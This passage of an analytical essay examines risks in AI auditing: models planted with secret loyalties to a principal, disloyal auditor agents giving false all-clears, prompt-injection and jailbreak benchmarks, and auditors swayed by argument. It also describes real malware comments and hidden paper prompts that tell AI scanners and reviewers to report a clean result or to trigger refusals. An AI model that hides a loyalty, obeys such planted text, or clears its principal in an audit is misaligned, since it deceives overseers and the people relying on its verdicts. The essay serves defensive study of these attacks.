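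*LoyalLens*, a July 2026 hackathon project by 2vane, tested a white-box method on planted loyalties. The project trained pairs of small models on nearly identical data. One model in each pair learned to favour a fictional principal, and the other learned to give neutral answers. A linear probe separated their activations perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts unrelated to the principal.

This result is a smaller advance than it sounds, because an auditor would rarely have a clean twin of the suspect model, and a probe for one principal did not work for another. 2vane contrasts the perfect score with the 0% that Lamerton and Roger got from black-box audits, but the two studies planted different loyalties and used different measures. Telling two known models apart is also easier than recognising a loyalty in one unknown model.

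2vane also fitted a line to the models' choices to measure whether they favoured the principal more strongly when it had more at stake, as they should if they cared about its interests. The models favoured the principal but did not treat its interests as a reason to act, so the probe found something closer to a bias than to a loyalty.

Other white-box results are mixed. The best white-box tool in the AuditBench experiments was the activation oracle, which answers questions about a target's activations in ordinary language. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it beat plain chat on eight of 14 behaviours, but this was in the group of models easiest to audit. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a wide range of falsehoods and tested them on cases including models lying about a hidden goal. It reports that probes can detect deception that a model does not put into words, although it cites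 an earlier test in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal. A lie detector may not help much with a model that biases its judgements in somebody's favour without saying anything it represents as false.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that, as in AuditBench, the way researchers plant a flaw affects how easily white-box tools find it. Success on one set of loyal models may therefore be weak evidence that the tools would find a loyalty someone else planted by another method.

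### A serious but addressable threat

Kwon, Lamerton and others made the general case for taking secret loyalties seriously in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They argue that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as a published instruction to favour the developer, but that secret loyalties need technical defences because they are designed to escape scrutiny. They consider the problem tractable because a loyalty has to favour some particular actor, which gives investigators something definite to look for. As part of their evidence that the threat is serious, they cite a deployed model that consulted one person's views.

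In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok did not have a secret loyalty in the usual sense, because nobody had planted one. But the case shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight without its developer announcing it. Lookups are fairly easy to notice, but a model that had absorbed the person's views in training would not need to look them up.

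*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a secret loyalty could emerge by accident if deferring to the boss earned good scores in training. Accidental loyalties are less dangerous, since no conspirator is waiting to use them. But if they turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be easier to deny, because an executive whose company's model favoured him could plausibly say that it had learned to do so by accident.

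### Whether loyalties are easier to stop than misalignment

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, by which he means hidden goals that emerge unintentionally from training. Most of his reasons depend on a secret loyalty having a human attacker behind it, who wants it to benefit somebody and can be caught.

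Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals to whom a model might be secretly loyal, mainly senior government officials and the leaders of AI companies. Insiders with access to training systems would add between 500 and 2,000 less likely ones. Auditors could test for loyalty to each principal, whereas nobody can list all the goals that a misaligned model might have. Kwon agrees that the list is finite but warns that each test takes substantial resources, because the auditor has to distinguish systematic favouritism from noise.

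Lamerton and Roger go further and say that a brute-force search through principals and activating conditions would be prohibitively expensive. That seems too pessimistic for a short list of principals. With 25 principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 audits of each combination, the search would take 25,000 audits. If each cost about $1, like the fine-tuning audits by Egler and colleagues, the total would be $25,000. Even with 2,000 principals, it would be only $2 million. The bigger difficulty is that the figure of 50 conditions is arbitrary, because nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a loyal model might act. A search that leaves out the right one may find nothing.

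An attacker also needs access to the training data, the weights or the instructions, all of which the developer controls. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that this gives the developer a chance to block the attack and may leave evidence in logs and data. Banerjee expects attackers to have AI research agents do the technical work, so they would have to describe what they want in fairly plain language. A company could then look for suspicious requests in its employees' chats with those agents. He also suggests that defenders could carry out an attack themselves and study the evidence it leaves, though he stresses that this is only a possibility.

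However, a human attacker can learn which audits the developer uses and keep adjusting the loyalty until the model passes them. No attacker does this for a motivation that arises by accident in training. Khilar's method for finding backdoors failed against this kind of adjustment, and there is no obvious reason why tests for loyalty would do better. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a loyal model's principal could also contribute money, authority or legal protection, and might control other loyal models.

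Fear of punishment may be a stronger defence than any single test. Developers can dismiss an employee who plants a secret loyalty, and other companies can refuse to hire that person, so Banerjee thinks they need to catch each attacker only once. Catching one misaligned model, by contrast, does not stop the next training run from producing another. Banerjee accepts that spies working for a foreign state are harder to remove or prosecute.

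His remaining argument is that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another's work. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of them at once if alignment is hard for everybody. Cross-checking fails if one actor infiltrates every leading company, or if one company gets so far ahead that no comparable model exists to check its own. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not.

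Even if all these arguments are right, they show only that secret loyalties are easier to stop than misalignment, which is itself hard to stop. Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring and security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining secure infrastructure, checks on training data, audits of finished models, and monitoring of models in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

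### If the auditor is the loyal model

Most of these arguments assume that someone trustworthy is examining the suspect model. If the auditing agent also has a secret loyalty, some of the advantages disappear.

To protect its principal, a disloyal auditor only has to recognise whose records it is reading and report that it found nothing. Lamerton and Roger's small models already made a comparable judgement about users and politicians. Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, but this is less reassuring for auditors than for models in general, because a disloyal auditor would not need to scheme very well. It would also be hard to tell that a false all-clear was deliberate, since honest auditing agents miss a great deal.

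The audited company would also be unusually well placed to exploit such a loyalty. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that a loyal model needs some way to recognise its principal, such as a password or a telling detail. This normally helps investigators, who can impersonate the principal and see how the model reacts. But in an audit, the company writes much of what the agent reads, so it can identify itself to the agent without special access.

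But an auditor's likely principals are easier to list. They are mainly its own developer, the companies it audits, their competitors, and governments with a stake in the result. A regulator can also test the auditor on cases with known answers. For example, the regulator could plant the same breach in many sets of logs, change only the company's name, and compare how often the auditor finds the breach for each company.

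The number of tests would depend on how much the agent favours its principal. Suppose it normally finds 56% of planted breaches, the rate at which Egler and colleagues' agent detected malicious fine-tuning jobs. If it always cleared its principal, ten tests under the principal's name would almost certainly expose it. If it found 40% of the principal's breaches, the regulator would need about 150 tests under each of the two names to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it found 51%, the regulator would need nearly 1,600 under each name. The test would also fail if the agent could tell it from a real audit, or if the agent protected its principal only when the breach was serious.

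Removing company names from real audits might help, but an agent could still recognise a company from its code or internal tools. Adding a second auditor from another developer would probably help more, but even honest auditors will often disagree, so the regulator would have to decide how to handle conflicting verdicts. If it accepted the more lenient verdict, a single agent could clear a company it was secretly loyal to. If it investigated whenever either agent reported a breach, that agent could not clear the company alone, but an agent loyal to a competitor could trigger investigations with false accusations.

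Evidence about the people involved is also harder to reach, because the developer of an auditing agent holds the records that could reveal who tampered with it. A regulator that only buys access to the model may never see those records. If the principal runs that company, the people who search the records may report to him. A regulator would therefore need access to the auditor's training records and independent tools to search them.

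## Adversarial tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection

Even if a regulator trusts the weights of its auditing agent, hostile text that the agent reads can still subvert it. Researchers have measured how often such text subverts language models, but mostly with agents doing ordinary work such as answering email or editing code. Some tests use a fixed list of attacks, while others let a program or a crowd of people keep trying new ones. Developers report their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

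### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that worked on earlier models. It takes few resources to run, and every model gets the same test. But a developer can train its model on the list, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something that isn't on it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading such tests can be. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed hostile text, scored how close each attempt came to working, and modified the best ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

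Most of the defences failed in over 90% of test cases. One of them trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Only 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark had got past it, but an automated search got past it in 96% of cases. The attack success rate against two others, which reword the prompt to emphasise what the user wants, rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. Jailbreaks succeeded in every test case against a model that its developers had trained to block them.

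Filters did little better, with three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested failing in over 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter could have caught them only by also blocking a lot of legitimate text. This would be a bigger problem in an audit, since a company's records are full of genuine notes about policies and exceptions.

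He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an "adaptive" attacker can mean one who knows how the defence works or one who attacks the same system repeatedly and learns from the results. One defence that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on a hidden check. Their search beat it in 76% of cases without information about the check and in 95% with full knowledge of the design. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but repeated attempts were usually enough to defeat the defence.

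An audited company might know the design of the regulator's agent, especially if the regulator has to publish it, but get few chances to attack the agent. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the company could practise attacks on that model first.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and picked the attack most likely to beat each defence. Their results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A group of skilled people might therefore still get through when a developer reports that an automated attacker found nothing.

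### Public competitions and transfer between models

*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou 2025) describes a competition hosted on the security company Gray Swan's platform and supported by several leading AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. For a month, participants tried to make 50 agents break their rules, for instance by leaking company data. The agents used models from ten developers. Participants got every agent to break its rules, with about 60,000 violations in more than two million attempts.

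Zou reports a 100% attack success rate, meaning that every agent failed at least once. Zou also reports one violation in every 25 chats, although the round totals give about one in 33. The 100% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the per-chat rate to one who gets a single chance.

Between 15% and 50% of the successful attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model. A regulator therefore gains only limited protection by keeping its auditor's model secret. A company could collect injections that work on publicly available models and hide several in its records, with a fair chance that one would work on an auditor the company had never been able to query.

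Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on another large public competition, on attacks hidden in the outside material that agents read, such as emails, documents and code repositories. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and CAISI's British counterpart. The testing therefore involves both the companies with the most to lose from bad results and the government bodies most likely to use AI auditors.

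### What system cards report

By December 2025, Zou saw very rapid progress in some newer models, and the 2026 system cards support this. The table of contents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists an outside benchmark, a live bug bounty, and separate tests for coding, web browsing and computer use (where the agent operates a computer through its screen).

The table shows how much the results vary with the setting and with the safeguards Anthropic adds around the model. The coding and computer-use figures come from VentureBeat's reports on two system cards. The browsing figures are shares of 148 tests and come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for the model Mythos Preview.

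| Setting | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of single attempts | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Computer use, within 200 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browsing | Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Browsing | Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview. For later models, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 rate was measured with safeguards, so the Fable 5 rate presumably was too.

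The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

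Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, even for the same kinds of attack. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A regulator that buys access to a model and writes its own auditing software may not get the safeguards that the developer adds to its own products. In a browser, Opus 4.6 failed 7% of the tests with those safeguards and 80% without them.

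Rates from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, whereas 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in another. The newer model may be weaker in this setting, but a stronger attacker could also explain the difference. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method, based on a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time. Differences in scores can be attributed to the models only if the attacker, setting, number of attempts and safeguards stay the same.

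Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It has temporarily left a wider safety margin in those safeguards while it works on reducing false alarms. In simulated agent tasks without the production safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

These tests measure whether users can get dangerous help from the model, not whether a company's chatbot could persuade an auditor to abandon its role. A wide safety margin could even leave a code audit unfinished, because the safeguards may block legitimate security questions. Something similar happened to GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiments by Slater and colleagues.

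Models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, which may affect these results too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found signs in the model's internal activations that it had recognised a test and changed a substantive choice because of it. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Those audits were not injection tests, but a model that suspects a test might treat a stranger's text more warily than it would in a real audit.

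### One attempt and many attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that succeeds 8% of the time has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.92^10).

Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with results for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The Opus 4.6 results are without extra safeguards.

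| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that the formula uses the same probability for every scenario, although some are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that a third of the scenarios resisted every attack and that each attempt on the rest had a 7% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 4.7%, but ten attempts would succeed in 34% of scenarios and 100 attempts in 67%. Both rates are close to those measured for Opus 4.5.

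That doesn't prove the explanation, because attackers who keep trying variations on a failed idea would also gain less from each attempt. Learning from failures would increase the gain, so the measured rates may combine several effects. The computer-use figures may also come from very few scenarios, since 11 and 8 out of 14 would give 78.6% and 57.1%.

Although a company usually can't repeat a real audit until it passes, it can make many attempts within one audit by hiding text in hundreds of files, and it can rehearse on similar models. A regulator choosing an auditor would therefore want to see attack success rates after many attempts. It would also want a separate rate for each scenario, because even if the average is low, its own audits may resemble the scenarios that attackers find easy.

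### Training on more attacks

Developers harden their agents by training them on attacks that have worked, and automated tools can now supply thousands of such attacks. He et al. tested whether training on more of them makes an agent safer. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on small open models in 560 practice tasks. Against one model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

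The researchers then trained fresh copies of each model on one collection or the other. One training method had the model imitate correct actions, and the other rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested the trained models against three unfamiliar attacks, two of which could adjust over about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

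| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks. The finding depends mainly on the first row, and even that difference, 19 against 11, could be due to chance. We can reasonably conclude that more attacks don't guarantee a safer agent, but the study is too small to establish that they usually make an agent less safe.

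Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. On these tasks, even the weaker of the trained versions was harder to hijack than the original, so the results don't show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools find a trick that works and then reuse it in different words. Both tools include a reward or adjustment meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

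To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each attack, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the techniques found so far explained attacks that the tools had not produced. RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model, while PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds. A tool rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These results support their explanation of why extra attacks add little. It is less clear why extra attacks would do harm, since RL-Hammer also stopped finding new techniques early on.

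The number of attacks an agent has resisted is therefore weak evidence of its security unless the developer also reports how varied those attacks were. Few developers can report this convincingly. *AutoPI* (2026) reviews existing attack tools and finds that none divides injection techniques into categories suitable for measuring coverage. It notes that the testing process for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but that Google has published neither its categories nor its coverage.

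Hardening also made the Llama model worse at ordinary tasks with no attack present. It completed 40% of them before training, but only 15 to 16% after imitation training and 26 to 30% after reward training. He and colleagues suggest that agents can learn to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. An auditor that did this would be hard to hijack, but a company could stop its audits by filling the records with suspicious-looking text.

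### From office agents to auditors

In most injection tests, the attacker tries to make the agent do something it shouldn't, such as send a file to a stranger, and a program can check whether it did. A company that wants a false all-clear from an AI auditor needs the auditor to leave something out, which is harder to measure because honest auditors also miss things. Low attack success rates in coding or browsing tests are encouraging, but they don't directly show how often hidden text could change an auditor's verdict.

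In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attack made a model perform a different classification task from the one it was given, such as checking a text for spam instead of judging its sentiment. The attack presented the new task as a clarification of the original, and the model's answers still looked normal. The defence was supposed to detect when a text had changed the model's task, but it failed every time. An instruction that redefined what counts as a breach could affect an audit in the same way.

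Audited companies face a risk that most attackers don't, because a failed injection stays in the records and gives a regulator who finds it strong evidence of bad faith. This should deter companies from using obvious injections, but less so from using ones that would pass for ordinary comments.

An auditing agent can also look for injections. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that developers can use to check whether the sources their own agents read contain hidden instructions. The auditing agent works out which sources a target agent can reach, sends the target realistic requests that make it read them, and examines the results. It then temporarily blocks the injections it has found so that it doesn't keep finding the same ones. It remained effective when the target had any of three defences that Nasr and colleagues had also broken.

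A regulator could run a similar search on a company's records before the main audit. The search could still be manipulated, because the language model that examines the results would read the same hostile text, and models used as monitors share the weaknesses of the models they monitor.

### Explanations that sway an auditor

An informal experiment in *Who Audits the Auditors?* showed that plain argument can also sway an auditor. It covered 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, one model had to defend a decision with some evidence, but not enough to meet the policy. An auditor model gave a private first verdict, and in most versions of the experiment the audited model then responded before the auditor gave its final verdict.

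In 12% of cases, the auditor changed an unfavourable verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" although the audited model's response contained no new evidence. When the audited model could not respond, the auditor approved none of 25 cases. That comparison is fairly weak, since an auditor with a true failure rate of 12% would make no mistakes in 25 cases about 4% of the time.

The auditor had often noticed the problem immediately, but after receiving the explanation, it mentioned the missing evidence only as a caveat and approved the decision. This is especially concerning in audits of AI companies, where many rules depend on arguable words such as "material" or "adequate".

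Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced the failure rate to 4%. The remaining failures were concentrated in the cases about disclosure, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could read the auditor's full reasoning. The audited model could then aim its explanation at the point the auditor was unsure about. A regulator could withhold the auditor's reasoning until the verdict is final, but that would make it harder for the company to correct a genuine misunderstanding.

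The auditor should have withheld approval in every case, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder also made it reject good explanations. If it did, false accusations would offset some of the improvement.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests that an auditor that objects that a requirement lacks support should be allowed to approve the decision only after receiving evidence for that requirement, or after withdrawing the requirement and explaining why. The post concedes that this rule is very strict, because a better analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change a verdict. A milder version would let the auditor change its mind but send every reversal without new evidence to a human. At the rates in this experiment, the extra work would be manageable.

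Human auditors can be influenced too. The post cites a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors wrote less reliable reports when the firms they audited chose and paid them. Rules about who pays the auditor address that problem, but they would not stop an AI auditor from being swayed by an explanation in its context.

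## Real cases of text written to mislead AI reviewers and scanners

Outside laboratory tests, people who spread malicious software and scientists who submit papers already write text for the AI systems that examine their work. Security companies scan software with language models, and some scientists use them to review papers. These systems are not auditing agents of the kind a regulator might use, but they have given both groups the chance to try what an audited AI company might one day try.

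### Malware that asks for a clean verdict

The security company Koi found one such attempt in a package on npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers get ready-made code. The package posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and stole passwords and access keys from computers where it was installed. One line of its code stored a message that the program never used. It contained instructions to its reader to forget everything it knew, and a claim that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available.

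Koi says it doesn't know whether the message ever fooled a scanner. The package probably stayed available for other reasons. Another scanning project had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm never removed it, and the vulnerability databases did not flag later versions. The message also backfired, because Koi's scanner looks for text addressed to AI tools and flagged the package for it. Koi sells this scanner, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

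Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice back to FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an outsider control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI models that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, although it generates none. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at the networking company Cisco found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. In June 2025, someone uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, with a message asking any AI model to reply that it had detected no malware. According to Information Security Buzz, researchers at the security company Check Point ran the file through an AI analysis system, which flagged it.

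### Malware that tries to stop the scan

In 2026 some attackers began trying to make the model refuse to review the code, instead of persuading it that the code was safe. To cause a refusal, a message only has to resemble something the model must not discuss.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a file from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The file opened with a passage made to look like classified documents about weapon systems, followed by the malicious code. Many AI services have a safety layer that monitors the model's inputs and outputs and can replace an answer with a refusal. If the passage set off this layer, the scanner would return nothing about the code. Cohen points out that the passage's position would not matter for a scanner that takes in the whole file at once, but at the top it can also stop an agent that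 reads the file in order before the agent reaches any code.

Files from a related campaign, Hades, contained a comment with fake system instructions followed by a request for help with nuclear and biological weapons. The programming language ignores comments, so the text did not affect how the malware ran. According to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), conventional checks still work on such files, including searches for known patterns and rules about how a program behaves. SecurityWeek counts 471 malicious files across the npm and Python packages that the campaign affected, but doesn't say how many contained text for AI readers.

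An established hacking group has also tried this. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The group put a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon in a comment, and the rest of the script installed a program that downloads more malware. In other recent attacks, the group had checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools, so it may simply have added AI scanners to the defences it prepares for.

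Other files seem designed to exhaust or confuse the scanner. ESET mentions an npm package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its input limit before it reached the script. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), the security company Socket, which found the package, thought it might be a protest or a joke more than an attack. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, describes Mac malware that tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors.

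ESET notes that another security company, StepSecurity, found a prompt in the Hades campaign that told the model both to disregard the malicious code and to report the package as clean.

### Whether the messages worked on scanners

None of these reports identifies a deployed scanner that cleared a malicious file because of such a message. This is only weak evidence that the messages fail, because researchers learn of an attempt when somebody notices the text, and a scanner that cleared the file would have given nobody a reason to look. Fetterman's survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, but his team finds samples by searching for this kind of language, so the survey can't show what share of malware contains it.

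Fetterman reports that in tests on the recovered files, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Adding the text takes almost no effort, so that success rate is useful to an attacker. It is also bad for a scanner's operator, though other checks can make up for some of the failures.

Cohen gave the Shai-Hulud file to several models in the ways people normally use them. The results depended more on whether a safety layer was triggered than on the model's ability.

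| Model | How Cohen ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every way he tried, including the chatbot and a coding agent | Blocked |
| Gemini | Through the programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen | Various, with Qwen running locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text as well, before the safety layer deleted the answer and replaced it with a refusal. Training the model to resist hidden instructions would not have helped, because it had not obeyed any. This was a test of one file, and the results may change whenever a company adjusts its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions a similar result from a user who gave a Hades file to Anthropic's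 Fable model and saw the chat pause, but doubts that the trick will be widely effective.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on what the scanning software does next. If it treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the malware gets through. If it sends the file to a person or another kind of scanner, as Cohen recommends, the planted text leads to closer scrutiny.

Fetterman's claim that such messages are always detectable because they have to be in plain text seems too optimistic. A search will find a comment that addresses AI models by name, as FRUITSHELL's did. But if its author had kept only the claim about prime numbers, the comment would have looked like any other programmer's note, and a scanner would have had to notice that the claim was false.

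### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review submitted papers, and many reviewers are short of time. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) cites an estimate that AI substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT appeared. An author could therefore reasonably expect that a language model might read their paper.

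In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. They used white text or tiny type so that people would not see the instructions. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on arXiv, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and harmless weaknesses to mention, such as small formatting problems in the figures.

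This kind of outline would be the hardest to notice in the finished review, because a review with a few mild criticisms looks more honest than one with none.

Lin treats 18 as a lower bound. The search could only find wording that Lin already knew to look for. Authors could also have put instructions into the version they submitted to a conference, which the public can't see, and removed them before posting the paper. So the 18 papers may come mostly from authors who were careless. Similar searches of four other preprint sites found nothing.

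One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would not need to benefit the author and could, for instance, ask for a review of some other paper. But many of the instructions were nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. Lin classes the practice as questionable research conduct, which is less serious than fraud.

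### Controlled tests of AI reviewers

Two early tests suggested that the hidden text made little difference. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and colleagues tried one of the real instructions. The model ignored the request to leave out negative points. Its review was very positive, but it had also rated the paper very highly without the instruction. In Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

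Better-written text has a greater effect. According to a literature survey in the paper *ChatGPT* (2025), Collu and colleagues went on to test carefully crafted prompts that could reliably change a review's tone or break the review process. Lin cites another experiment in which text inserted into papers raised their average score from 5.34 to 7.99.

The largest of these tests, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025), had ten models each review the same 1,000 papers, drawn at random from the submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Keuper told the models that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Each model reviewed the papers without an injection, with a short text calling the paper very good and asking for high scores, and with a matching text calling it very bad. The table shows the share of papers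 that each model rated "borderline accept" or better, and how often it gave a rating that doesn't exist on the conference's scale.

| Model | Invalid ratings | No injection | Favourable text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
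| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers rated the same papers positively 43% of the time. Six of the ten models did so at least 85% of the time without any injection, although their instructions stressed how selective the conference was. Keuper writes in the summary that the rate is above 95% "in many models", but the results show a rate that high for only two.

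This leniency can hide a model's vulnerability if it is tested only with favourable text. The favourable text raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate by only six points, because the model already accepted 94% of the papers. One or two planted hostile sentences lowered that rate to zero. With GPT-5 mini, whose unmanipulated ratings were closest to those of the human reviewers, the favourable text turned 46% of the papers from rejections into acceptances.

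Three models barely reacted to the planted text, but this is not good evidence that they can resist it. More than half of their ratings were invalid, so they may have ignored the planted text for the same reason they ignored the rating scale. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate.

These results apply to a reviewer who pastes a paper into a model and copies out the answer. A reviewer who also read the paper might notice that the praise was undeserved. The hidden text must also reach the model, and Keuper found that whether it does depends on the software that reads the file. ChatGPT and two common text-extraction tools picked up white and tiny text, while Google's Gemini chatbot did not, apparently because it works from an image of the page. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones resist injection far better in browsing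 tests. But a request for a kinder review is a much milder instruction than those in most such tests.

### A conference that planted its own instructions

The organisers of ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, used hidden text to catch reviewers instead. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, described in ICML's *LLM Policy*. The stricter one banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The other allowed reviewers to use language models to help them understand a paper. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

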